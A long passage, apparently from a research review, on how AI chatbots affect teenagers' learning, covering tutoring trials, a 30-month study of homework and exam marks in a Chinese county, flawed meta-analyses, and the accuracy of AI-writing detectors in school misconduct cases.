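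In a trial that Walker and colleagues include, Barcaui had 85 Brazilian business undergraduates, all adults, prepare a presentation with ChatGPT or with traditional sources. The ChatGPT users reported spending 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, but they showed a poorer understanding of the subject in a surprise test 45 days later.

In Turkey, students spent more time with the tutor that had guardrails than with the plain chatbot, and in the American middle schools the AI tutor slowed practice down. Tutors with guardrails therefore offer little to a student who wants to finish sooner, and their benefits for learning have been uneven.

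### Ways to keep students thinking

Trials so far give little support to Kosmyna's suggestion that people should think first and use AI afterwards, and the ones in the Stanford review that tested it directly used university students. Singh and colleagues had 97 graduate students write hints for fixing faulty computer code. Those who could see the AI's hints only after submitting their own wrote better hints but did no better on a later test. Fischer and colleagues had 334 students in Germany study economics for 25 minutes, and those who had to wait ten minutes for the chatbot learned less than those who could use it at once.

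However, a ten-minute wait is a poor substitute for an attempt, since a student can spend it doing nothing. Making students answer first may also affect their trust in AI. In a trial by Islam and colleagues with 42 American undergraduates, those who had to answer before consulting AI rated it as less credible than those who could use it freely. That might lead them to check its answers more, but the researchers did not measure checking.

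Making notes is a better tested way of keeping teenagers engaged with a text. In the experiment in England that Rogers describes, Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 study two passages with a chatbot, with their own notes or with both. Pupils who made notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. So the chatbot did no obvious harm when pupils also worked on the text themselves. Pupils still preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

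Among teenagers, results for chatbots that withhold answers are mixed. Blasco and Charisi gave 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain an hour with different chatbots. A chatbot that asked Socratic questions engaged students more than one that answered directly, but they found it less helpful. Students also did better with a chatbot that explained its reasoning than with one that gave only the solution. Kao and colleagues tested ChatGPT's Study Mode on 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan, who then scored higher on argument and critical thinking than classmates who got peer feedback or no support. Fütterer and colleagues gave 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 either standard ChatGPT or a version with added prompts about study strategies, and found no such advantage for the added prompts.

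In a study of 199 American college students, Cao and colleagues found that those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away scored higher afterwards than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. This seems to contradict the Turkish trial, but the Americans were getting feedback on answers they had already given, while students in Turkey could ask for the solution before trying anything. Students who see the answer first can skip the attempt that feedback would otherwise correct. If that is the reason, designers should focus less on hiding the answer than on when students see it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on teenagers.

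The evidence is weakest for lessons in judging AI output. The Stanford review lists no trial of such lessons with teenagers. In the closest study, by Anand and Idan, 179 American undergraduates studied for three days with ChatGPT or other sources. A conceptual roadmap and a suggested order of study helped beginners only slightly, and students who were already good at prompting AI and checking its output gained the most. Sivenas's lessons near Athens changed what 16-year-olds said they would do, but the study had no comparison group. Fan and Chang's undergraduates got better at finding errors after four rounds of practice, which is a reason to try the same with school pupils.

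| Approach | Trial | Teenagers? | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor with guardrails | Bastani and colleagues | Yes | Four 90-minute sessions | Same exam scores as with textbooks, better than with a plain chatbot |
| Supervised AI tutor after a wrong answer | LearnLM team | Yes | About seven weeks | Better than hints on the next topic |
| Teacher-led lessons with AI | Google in Sierra Leone | Yes | Eight weeks | Maths scores up 0.258 SD |
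| Making notes as well as using a chatbot | Kreijkes and colleagues | Yes | Two passages | Better memory than with the chatbot alone |
| Socratic questions | Blasco and Charisi | Yes | One hour | More engaging, but students found it less helpful |
| Waiting for the chatbot | Fischer and colleagues | No | 25 minutes | Worse than using it at once |
| Guidance on studying with AI | Anand and Idan | No | Three days | Slight benefit for beginners |

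None of these trials gave teenagers both an unrestricted chatbot and a restricted one and recorded which they opened. The school or the researchers usually chose the tool. Outside trials, restricted tools seem likely to fare poorly. Few American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork have used a tutor such as Khanmigo, and ChatGPT's Study Mode has a button that shows the answer. A tutor that works well in a supervised lesson may therefore help very little with homework.

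The longest of the trials with teenagers avoided the problem by giving everyone the same AI tutor. Chung and colleagues taught Python to 770 high school students in Taipei over five months. For half of them, software chose the next practice problem based on how they were doing, while the rest worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 SD higher on an exam taken without AI. According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, beginners gained more than students who already knew some Python, and the researchers think the gain came from greater engagement with the practice. All the students had volunteered for the course. None went without AI, so the trial can't show whether using AI was better than not using it.

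### How far to trust the research

There are very few good experiments, though the number is growing fast. Walker and colleagues found 20 papers with strong causal evidence up to September 2025 and another 32 by the end of June 2026. Those 32 came from 868 new papers, 201 of which were trials or quasi-experiments. Fewer than half of the 42 papers in which students used the AI involved school pupils. The review also found no evidence on whether gains last, since the follow-up tests were given at most a few weeks after the lessons. It draws mainly on preprints and can miss journal articles, which may be why it doesn't include the Harvard or Nigerian trials.

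*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) covers 39 meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many others into an average, on AI in education. All 39 report substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, examined 14 of them and found serious flaws in all 14. Some of the pooled studies contained impossible statistics or cited papers that don't exist. Others did not measure learning from AI, including one in which nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions.

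The nursing students would presumably have learned something from three hours a week with an instructor even without AI, which makes it hard to tell how much the AI contributed. The Nigerian trial has a milder form of the same weakness. Lawson and colleagues checked two well-known meta-analyses of ChatGPT for this problem. According to a summary by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, most of the underlying studies had not compared like with like.

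A journal from the publisher of *Nature* has since retracted one of those two, which it published in May 2025. According to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University pooled 51 studies and concluded that ChatGPT improved students' learning. Two scholars in Norway, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, later raised concerns about the paper. According to the *Retraction Note*, the editor lost confidence in its conclusions because of discrepancies in the analysis, and Wang and Fan did not respond to letters about the retraction. Before the paper was retracted, readers had viewed it some 400,000 times.

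Even careful pooling is difficult when researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones. O'Neill found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited work on its benefits. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by Bartoš and colleagues, corrects for publication bias across 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. The correction reduces the average benefit by about two-thirds, to 0.196 SD, with a plausible range from zero to 0.323. The effect in any new study could lie anywhere between −1.5 and +1.9 SD, so a teacher can learn almost nothing from the average about the particular tool she is using.

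Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, thinks it is wrong to ask whether AI works in education. She told Barshay that this is like asking whether maths education works, since the answer depends on how people teach it. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis updated as new studies appear, covers only generative AI in mathematics. But even that narrower category would include both the plain chatbot and the tutor from the Turkish trial, although the chatbot lowered exam scores and the tutor did not.

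Narrative reviews can distinguish between different ways of using AI. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) concludes that general-purpose chatbots without guardrails can harm critical thinking. This conclusion carries some weight because Microsoft sells a general-purpose chatbot. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reaches a similar conclusion. Its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* finds that AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use, but that outsourcing tasks to it without such guidance improves performance "with no real learning gains".

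The warning about outsourcing is, if anything, too mild for the Turkish result, where students with the plain chatbot ended up behind those who had only their textbooks. The encouraging half is harder to apply. The Turkish tutor also included teachers' guidance but produced no gain in the exam, whereas pupils in Sierra Leone gained with a teacher in the room. The OECD's condition therefore has more support for lessons with a teacher present than for a teenager working alone with a tutoring bot.

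## What school records in China show over 30 months

The trials in the previous section tested students at most a few weeks after their lessons, and the students usually didn't choose the chatbot. Researchers can use school records to follow teenagers for years while they do ordinary homework with whatever tool they like. The largest set of records comes from a county in central China, where Strömberg and colleagues compared 30 months of marks with students' reports of when they began using AI.

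### Nine schools in one county

The county has more than a million people and an annual output of just under $6,000 per person, which makes it typical of China away from the richer coast. In late June 2025 its education bureau surveyed students in grades 7 to 12 at five junior and four senior high schools. Teachers sent the questionnaire to their class chat groups and told students to look up when they had registered for their AI apps. The 26,811 students who took part were about 90% of the county's secondary students.

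The bureau also supplied the marks. Each weekend students open and submit their assignments on a digital platform, which records how long each one took. Their own teachers write and mark monthly closed-book exams in all their subjects. Two provincial exams matter far more because the Zhongkao, at the end of grade 9, determines which high school a student can enter, and the Gaokao, at the end of grade 12, determines college admission.

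Strömberg and colleagues rescaled all marks so that 100 is the average for students who had not yet started using AI. The bureau had records only from each student's current school, so a complete series of exam marks exists only for students who were in grades 9 and 12 in 2025. The homework records cover 18,345 students over 20 months.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Researchers estimate the effect of AI use with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much users' marks changed and subtract how much non-users' marks changed over the same months, which estimates how much the users' marks would have changed without AI. Comparing the two groups' marks at one moment proves little, because these students weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Comparing a student's marks before and after she starts isn't enough either, because exams vary in difficulty and the material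 gets harder.

Students who took up AI spent an average of 64 minutes on a homework assignment beforehand and 45 minutes about six months later. Students who never took it up spent 64 minutes throughout.

Effect = (45 − 64) − (64 − 64) = −19 minutes

Subtracting the non-users' change makes no difference here because their scores stayed the same, but it matters when something affects every student. If a harder exam in June lowered every student's score by three points, a user whose score fell from 100 to 77 would have lost 23 points and a non-user three, so the estimated effect of AI would be −20 points.

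Students started in different months, so Strömberg and colleagues made a separate calculation for each starting month g and each later month t:

ATT(g, t) = E[Y(t) − Y(g−1) | started in month g] − E[Y(t) − Y(g−1) | never started]

Y(t) is a student's mark in month t, Y(g−1) is her mark in the last month before she would have started, and E is the average over a group. ATT, the "average treatment effect on the treated", is here the effect on students who took up AI. The researchers then averaged the results over all starting months.

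The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the users' marks would have followed the same trend as the non-users' marks if the users had never started.

### Better homework, worse exams

The effects grew for about six months and then levelled off, except in the entrance exams, where they took about two years to reach full size. The table gives both the full effect and the average effect on all users, including those who had only just started.

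| Outcome | Average effect on all users | Full effect | Time to full effect | Full effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework time | 12 minutes less | 19 minutes less (30%) | 6 months | |
| Homework marks | 11% higher | 18% higher | 6 months | 1.9 |
| Monthly exams | 13% lower | 20% lower | 6 months | 1.4 |
| Zhongkao | 7% lower | 24% lower | 2 years | 1.5 |
| Gaokao | 7% lower | 18% lower | 2 years | 1.3 |

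These records also give the best measure so far of how much time teenagers save. Teenagers save 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, out of the 42 to 44 hours that students in the county spend studying.

Strömberg and colleagues attribute the slow growth of the entrance exam losses to what the exams cover. Monthly exams test recent lessons, so by summer a student who started using AI in January would be tested almost entirely on work she had done with it. The Zhongkao and Gaokao test several years of material, most of which she would have learned before she started. If this is right, an experiment that lasts a few weeks will miss much of the harm.

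Monthly exam scores may have taken six months to fall because students had to learn how to get AI to do their homework. Their homework time fell month by month. In the Turkish trial, where the chatbot already had the practice problem on the screen, marks fell in the first session.

### Homework finished too quickly

The researchers inferred outsourcing from how long students took on assignments, because they did not observe the students using AI. Students who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. The researchers counted AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing the work, and those who took less than 45 as outsourcing it fully. By this definition, 58% of users outsourced and 34% did so fully. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, the figures were 81% and 50%.

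The marks suggest that AI users' faster homework was not just a gain in efficiency. Among students without AI, those who took longer over homework got better marks on both the homework and the exams. AI users who finished in 20 to 45 minutes got very high homework marks and very low exam marks, and within that range an extra ten minutes made almost no difference to either. Their homework marks were also about what the chatbots would have scored. Strömberg and colleagues cite tests in which two Chinese models answered around 90% of school questions correctly. If these students had found and fixed the chatbots' mistakes, they should have scored higher than the chatbots, so they probably corrected very little.

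Users who took between 45 and 50 minutes had lower homework marks than faster users but much higher exam marks. They were probably doing part of the work themselves, which lowered their homework marks but helped them in the exam. A teacher who saw only the homework would have misjudged which students would do better in the exam. Among users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest homework marks had the lowest exam marks.

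The 50-minute cutoff is still rough. A student might leave an assignment open during dinner or solve the problems on paper before opening it. Students might also use AI for the small weekday tasks that the platform doesn't time. The definition describes groups fairly well, but it wouldn't justify accusing an individual student.

Press accounts have often exaggerated these shares. Benjamin Riley, an American critic of AI in schools, wrote in his newsletter essay *The 50 Percent Problem* that about half of all students had fully outsourced their homework. Riley (2026) corrected this in a later version, *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, to half of AI users after five months of use. Since about 80% of students used AI, that is at most 40% of all students, and fewer in practice because many had started recently. He still describes falls of 24% and 18% in the entrance exams as falls in "overall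 student performance", but those figures apply only to students who had used AI for two years or more.

### Who lost most

| Group | Full effect on monthly exams |
|---|---|
| Social sciences (average) | −27% |
| Maths and sciences (average) | −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |
| Grades 7 to 9 | −24% |
| Grades 10 to 12 | −17% |
| Boys | −21.6% |
| Girls | −18.4% |
| Top third before AI | −24% |
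| Bottom third before AI | −16% |
| Up to one hour of AI a week | −5% |
| Five hours of AI a week or more | −30% |

Students' marks fell most in subjects where fewer of them said they used AI. In the survey, 66% reported using it for maths and 55% for English, but only 30% to 40% for any other subject. If only the students who used AI for politics and geography had lost marks in those subjects, they would have had to lose more than half their marks. So either students under-reported where they used AI, or using it in one subject also harms work in others, perhaps because students get less practice at concentrating. Most experiments have tested maths, programming or foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects with the largest losses.

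Younger students lost more. Teachers told the researchers that senior students had more supervised work and less freedom to use AI. By contrast, Rismanchian and colleagues found that in American records from the maths platform ALEKS, time on word problems fell far more in high school than in middle school. The two studies measured different things, but both results would make sense if the harm depended on how much unsupervised work students do. American teenagers tend to get more of it as they grow older, while students in this Chinese county seem to get less.

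Boys reported using AI for more hours each week than girls, which explains 2.7 points of the 3.2-percentage-point difference between them. Boys' homework time fell only slightly more than girls'.

Strong students' losses are larger partly because of how they are measured. The researchers express every loss as a percentage of the overall average, so if students who start at 112 and 88 each lose a fifth of their marks, they lose about 22 and 18 points. That would account for roughly half of the gap in losses between the top and bottom thirds. The rest may be because strong students were learning more from their homework, and so lost more when they stopped doing it.

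The loss also shrank over time. Students who had been using AI for exactly five months were about 25% down in early 2023 and about 16% down in June 2025. The loss shrank in much the same way within one group that had started in October 2022, so a change in the kind of student who takes up AI doesn't explain it. The researchers suggest that students or teachers are adapting. If so, the change is slow and may not last. Riley points out that companies now market agents to students, and he expects the share of students who avoid AI to fall.

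### Why schools were slow to react

A fall of a fifth in exam marks could be missed at first because few students in the county used AI until September 2024. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam mark by only 3.4% in the two school years to June 2024. By June 2025, after many more students had started using it, the estimated reduction was 9.9%.

Teachers also see a student in only one subject. Among students who don't use AI, about 4% of single-subject marks fall this far over six months, so a geography teacher with 55 pupils would see it happen to one or two of them even if none of them used AI. Only the student and her parents see all her exam marks fall together, and they also see her homework marks rise. The exam marks fall a little each month, with no bad week that would lead anyone to suspect the chatbot.

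### Whether AI caused the fall

Before the users took up AI, their exam marks differed from the non-users' by only about 0.2%, and the two groups' marks moved together for ten months. The two groups also came from similar families, but many of those families may have reported their income wrongly. About three-quarters of the students are listed as having a household income below 1,000 yuan a month, in a county where monthly output per person is around 3,500 yuan. The match on income is therefore less reassuring than the match on marks.

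Similar trends before students took up AI don't guarantee similar trends afterwards. In *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, a World Bank blog post, Gabriel Demombynes suggests that some outside event may have pushed students towards AI and lowered their marks at the same time. Many Chinese parents leave their children with relatives while they work in distant cities, and those children's marks often drop. Such a child might turn to a chatbot because there is nobody at home to ask. Strömberg and colleagues answer that if such events were common, they would also lower the marks of students who did not use AI. They compared each non-user's marks with his or her average six to ten months later, and found a fall of 12 points or more in only four of 212,370 cases. Demombynes accepts that outside events can't fully explain the drop in AI users' marks, and thinks they probably played a minor part.

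Students' reports of when they started using AI are a weaker point. If students had given dates that were too late, their marks would have appeared to fall before they took up AI, but no such fall appeared. The researchers argue that dates that were too early, such as the day a student registered an account she didn't use for months, would only make the effect look slower to arrive. Some students may also have denied using AI at all. Rismanchian's earlier study of 70 undergraduates in the United States found that more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI denied using it. Similar denials in China would have put hidden users among the non-users and made the measured loss too small. There were probably few hidden users, because hardly any self-declared non-users finished homework as fast as chatbot users did.

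The earliest starting dates are hard to accept. A student who reported starting in October 2022 did so a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was banned in China. Strömberg and colleagues note that some students reached OpenAI's models through software that hides a user's location, but Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the survey, did not appear until August 2023. Yet the marks of students who reported starting in the autumn of 2022 had fallen by about 25% after five months, compared with about 16% for those who started about two years later with much better tools. If the early group had registered for an app that later added a chatbot, their marks should have held up until the chatbot arrived.

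This puzzle affects the figures for two years of use more than the other results, because they depend entirely on students who had started by June 2023, before Doubao existed. Most users started after September 2024, when good free tools were available, and the 16% loss measured in June 2025 comes from students who had started that winter.

The entrance exam results are also less certain because each student takes the Gaokao only once, so there is no earlier Gaokao mark for comparison. The researchers instead estimated the effect in two ways. Comparing users with non-users, while holding earlier marks and family background constant, gave an average loss of about 5% in both exams. Using each student's last monthly exam before taking up AI as the "before" mark gave a loss of 7%. As a check, they looked at the Zhongkao of June 2022, which the grade 12 students had taken before they used AI,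 and found no difference between students who later used it and those who didn't.

That check supports a loss of 5% to 7% for the average user better than it supports the two-year figures. In June 2025, the students with two years' use were those who had started in 2023, so the records can't fully separate the effect of long use from other differences between early and later starters. Early starters had slightly better marks to begin with, and strong students lost more. The delay is one of the less certain findings, though The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* presents it as the main one.

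Teachers could have hidden or exaggerated the losses in the monthly exams by changing the questions. In county-wide exams, where every school uses the same paper, the loss was 23%. Teachers have even less influence over the entrance exams. The people who write them live in a closed facility until the exams are over, and two examiners mark each written answer without knowing whose it is. Strömberg and colleagues also found that non-users' marks did not depend reliably on how many of their classmates used AI.

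### An unusually large effect

A loss of 1.4 SD would take a student from the middle of the year group to about the eighth percentile. Education researchers almost never see effects of this size. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. Riley compares the loss with estimated American pandemic losses of about 0.25 SD in maths and 0.13 SD in reading.

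The drop looks this large partly because the researchers averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less between students than marks in single subjects do, so the same drop looks about twice as large in SD. The loss in maths alone is still very large, at 0.84 SD, which would take an average student to about the 20th percentile.

Strömberg and colleagues point out that their 20% loss is close to the 17% loss in the Turkish trial, but a percentage of the average score depends on how hard the exam was. Turkish students scored only about 32 out of 100 without AI, so their 17% loss was a small number of points, about 0.2 SD. Measured in SDs, the Chinese loss in maths is four times as large, although the Chinese students had used AI for six months and the Turkish students for only four lessons.

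The lost study time also seems too small to explain the drop in marks. Students cut their weekly studying by only 5% to 6%, but their marks fell by 20%. The researchers offer several explanations. Practising answers teaches more per hour than most other kinds of study. Students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource weekday work too, which the records miss. And a student who hasn't practised last week's algebra learns less from this week's lesson.

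The loss of marks on the monthly exams is real, but it may overstate how much less students understand. The exams often resemble homework and textbook questions, so students who did their own homework have in effect practiced for them. In the podcast episode *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, Henkel (2026), an AI researcher at Oxford, notes that the study reveals little about the quality of the exams and measures homework time only indirectly.

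There is strong evidence that AI use lowered marks in this county. Marks fell after students started using AI, and fell more among those who used it for more hours, while students did their homework faster and better. The exact size of the drop is much less certain. Even for students who used AI for an hour a week or less, the estimated drop is 5%, which is large by the usual standards of education research.

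### The dispute over "intelligent use"

About a fifth of the long-term users spent 50 minutes or more on their homework and did about as well in exams as non-users who spent that long. The debate since August 2026 has been mostly about this fifth.

The Economist, which brought the study to a wide audience, concluded that AI can make learning more productive, but "only for those who use the technology intelligently". Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued on social media that students who use AI do at least as well as others after controlling for study time. Miller (2026), in *AI's learning penalty is avoidable*, draws the same lesson, and The Decoder interprets the study as showing that AI isn't harmful by default. Riley replies that controlling for study time "erases the major findings of this research".

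Controlling for study time means comparing only students who spent equally long on their homework. This makes sense when study time differs for reasons unrelated to AI, but here AI is the main reason it differs. Similarly, comparing lift users with others who climb the same number of stairs would be a poor way to find out whether lifts make office workers less fit, because it leaves out the people who stopped climbing.

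So the two sides are answering different questions. Riley asks what happened to students after they took up AI, and most of them worked less and learned less. Richards asks whether students learn less from an hour of homework when a chatbot is open, and these records suggest that they don't. Strömberg and colleagues support the second answer with algebra. Suppose that, among users who spend a given time on homework, a share s really use AI for it and average A in exams, while the rest average N, the same as non-users who spend that long. The users' overall average is then sA + (1 − s)N. In the records this is about equal to N, which can be true only if A equals N or s is zero. But s must be above zero, because these users get higher homework marks than the non-users.

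The comparison still makes the careful users look slightly better off than they are. Non-users spent 64 minutes on average, and those who spent longer did better in exams. A student who has cut her time from 65 minutes to 55 does about as well as a non-user who takes 55, but worse than she would have done before. This may be why the researchers report "small learning losses" for this group rather than none.

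The records give even less support to the claim that careful users do better than non-users. On a chart of exam marks against homework time, marks rise for users who took 75 minutes or more. David Strömberg told Riley that this group was only 20 students, each in a single month, and that after five months of use only four students ever took longer than 65 minutes. Taking up AI seems to have almost completely ended the longest homework sessions.

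The records also don't show that other students could copy the careful fifth. Those students had about average marks before AI, so they weren't just the cleverest. But they may have had stricter parents, cared more about learning or known better how to use a chatbot, and the researchers can't tell which. If parents made the difference, making other students spend longer on homework might help them. But if skill with a chatbot did, a student who outsources the work and is told to spend an hour on it might finish in 25 minutes and wait out the rest. Henkel suggests that the careful students used AI to help with the work, which fits their marks, but nobody recorded what they typed.

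The Chinese records support the cost rule's prediction that AI does most harm where it replaces effort. A student who keeps working can avoid the loss, but after five months four in five students left to themselves had not.

### Records from other countries

No other country has published records that link individual teenagers' AI use to their exam marks over several years. The main contrary evidence comes from American regions. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (Huntington-Klein, 2026) looks for regions where ChatGPT traffic drops sharply when schools close for the summer, presumably because many students there use it for schoolwork. It compares these regions with others on college entrance exams and 75 other school tests, and finds almost no difference in results in maths or English, or among strong or weak students. It also compares pupils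 in grades 3 to 8, most of them probably too young to use ChatGPT for schoolwork, to check whether heavy-use regions were recovering from the pandemic at a different speed.

This contradicts the Chinese study less than it seems to. Huntington-Klein measured ChatGPT use only in 2023 and 2024, and the Chinese researchers estimate that AI had lowered their county's average by only 3.4% by mid-2024. If one region had a fifth more users than another, their averages would then have differed by about 0.7%, which is very hard to detect among 75 tests. Huntington-Klein also acknowledges that regional averages can hide losses for some students behind gains for others. But if large numbers of American teenagers had been losing as many marks as the Chinese students since early 2023, some trace should probably have appeared. His results are evidence against a large early loss in the United States, but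 they don't show what has happened since.

The ALEKS records agree better with the Chinese ones, though readers may have seen an exaggerated version of the ALEKS result. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that students used to answer about 80% of word problems correctly in supervised placement tests and now answer about 60% correctly, and equates this with a 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer. But a 25% fall in the odds would only lower 80% to 75%, since the odds would go from four to one to three to one. The drop to 60% comes from raw averages, while the 25% comes from the comparison with graph problems.

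University records show the same difference between supervised and unsupervised work, although the students are adults. Huntington-Klein describes a study at a large Israeli university in which marks rose by about 1 point out of 100 in courses where AI could do the work, and by 2.5 points for the weakest students. Those students then did no better in later courses where AI was less useful. At the University of California, Berkeley, according to The Decoder, the share of top grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses heavy in writing and programming. The rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework, with no comparable rise in supervised exams.

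The widest comparison comes from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. In the 2025 round, students who never or almost never used AI to draft written assignments averaged 509 points in science, while those who did so daily or almost daily averaged 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). That gap is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. PISA tests each student only once, and much of the gap could exist because struggling students use AI more anyway.

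OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA report, makes a distinction similar to the one in the Chinese records. In most countries, students who used AI for particular tasks did worse than those who didn't. Students who used it about once a week to help them learn did as well as non-users. Frequent users who had learned at school how to judge the quality of AI information scored slightly higher than students who rarely or never used AI. Students from better-off families reported such lessons more often, so the lessons may explain only part of the difference. Time spent on homework has fallen by 11% since 2022 across OECD countries, to 1.4 hours a day, though the OECD does not attribute this to AI.

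## Accusations, school rules and the future of homework

Students in the Chinese county who outsourced their homework got better marks for it and did worse only in exams. A student whose teacher spots AI text can lose marks much sooner. Some students who wrote every word themselves also lose marks because their teachers suspect them of using AI.

### A history project in Hingham

The best-documented case comes from Hingham High School in Massachusetts, where a pupil's parents sued the school. Levenson (2024), the federal judge who heard their first request, set out the facts in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

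In the autumn of 2023, all the school's juniors (aged about 16 or 17) had to research a topic for the National History Day contest. The history teacher, Susan Petrie, says she allowed AI for brainstorming but not for the notes, script or final project. The pupil and a partner planned a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. They pasted text from Grammarly into their script without crediting it. The first footnote cited a book that does not exist, *Hoop Dreams: A Century of Basketball* by Robert Lee, and the third cited another nonexistent book, by "Jane Doe".

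Turnitin, a service that checks students' work for copying and AI text, flagged parts of the script. Petrie then found large pasted blocks in the document's revision history. The pupil had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while other students had spent seven to nine hours. When teachers asked him about it, he admitted using Grammarly and described the prompt he had typed. He had saved at least six hours, and searching for either title would have exposed the problem within a minute.

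He got a Saturday detention and zeros for the notes and the script, and had to start again alone on a new topic. The school's honor society rejected him at first but admitted him in October 2024. His grade for the year was a C-plus. Petrie calculated that, judged on quality alone, the script would have earned 24 points out of 30 and his grade would have been a B-minus. It's unclear from the ruling how she treated the false footnotes, but by themselves they apparently would have lowered his grade only slightly. His grade fell more because she discovered that AI had written the text.

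The parents argued that the school had not properly told students its rules on AI. Their lawyer told WBUR (2024) that the punishment was severe and was affecting the boy's ability to move on with his life. The handbook's paragraph on cheating didn't mention AI, which supported the parents' argument. The boy also testified that he thought a lesson on AI in his English class applied only to that class, and some of the slides do refer to "this class". But Levenson found that any student in the boy's position would have understood that pasting in AI text without credit broke the rules. He also doubted that a federal court should second-guess teachers on grades and detentions, and on 20 November 2024 he refused to order the school to change the record.

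That ruling was preliminary, and the family's lawyer said the case would continue (Meyer, 2024, *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*). But in February 2025, the parents agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice" (Law360, 2025), which means they cannot bring the same claims again. The case never went to a full trial.

### How detectors work and how often they are wrong

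An AI detector estimates whether AI wrote a text. GPTZero relies on how predictable each word is to a language model and how much that predictability varies. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so their prose is usually more predictable than a person's, and more evenly so. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers, programs trained on examples of human and AI writing.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of all three. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each that well-known writers had published before ChatGPT existed. Three leading models wrote the AI texts, either from a short request or by imitating a writer after seeing five of that writer's passages.

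| Detector | Human texts flagged as AI | AI texts missed, short request | AI texts missed, imitating a writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

A detector that wrongly flags one human text in a thousand would still have about a 60% chance of making no mistakes on 495 passages. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts. This makes the low rate more credible. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the result agrees with Epoch's.

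Desai and colleagues also found that general chatbots can now detect AI writing as well as specialised detectors. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts, and Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human ones. A teacher can now check an essay reliably by pasting it into a chatbot, but only if she uses a strong model. In a smaller sample, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mistook about 14% of the fully human texts for AI writing. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55%, barely better than chance.

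Detectors' poor reputation comes partly from older and weaker tools. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that free open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human texts, while Pangram made almost no errors. A Cleveland English teacher told NPR (2025) that the year before, GPTZero had rated a chapter of her dissertation about 90% AI-written.

Even the best detectors have trouble with texts that a student and a chatbot wrote together. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports that detectors did well on essays written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, but worse on AI rewrites of human essays and on short texts. Mixed texts are common. A high school student who surveyed others around San Francisco for an essay in The Markup (2025) found nobody who admitted handing in unaltered AI text. In Common Sense Media's much larger survey,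 a quarter of the AI users admitted using an answer unchanged, but a larger share had corrected or reworded one.

For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini improve the prose of 642 published research abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results, depending on when the originals appeared, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The researchers then ran the AI versions through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to get it past detectors, and fewer than 4% were still flagged. So a student who asks AI to polish her own draft may be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write everything and then humanises it. However, the request to Gemini went beyond correcting grammar, research abstracts are not school essays, and Pangram has released a newer version since the test.

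Evidence is mixed on whether AI detectors are biased against students who write in a second language. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from almost 7,500 applicants to an American master's programme. The detector flagged virtually none of the essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and international applicants had no more false alarms than others. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also concludes that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. However, *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional English editing. The editing changed the scores of seven of 13 detectors by an amount that matters in practice, although the author and content stayed the same.

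People are worse than good software at detecting AI writing. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge a mixture of essays, half of them probably AI-generated. GPTZero did not classify as AI-generated about a third of the essays that the officers thought were more likely AI. An em dash is even weaker evidence for accusing a student than the officers' judgments were.

### Students who say they wrote it themselves

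A 17-year-old in Maryland told NPR that teachers had accused her of using AI on three assignments in one school year. For one, which partly described the music she listens to, a teacher sent her a screenshot from a detector showing a 30.76% probability of AI use. She denied it and asked the teacher to try another detector, but got no reply and lost marks. According to her mother, the teacher later said they had never seen her message and no longer believed she had used AI.

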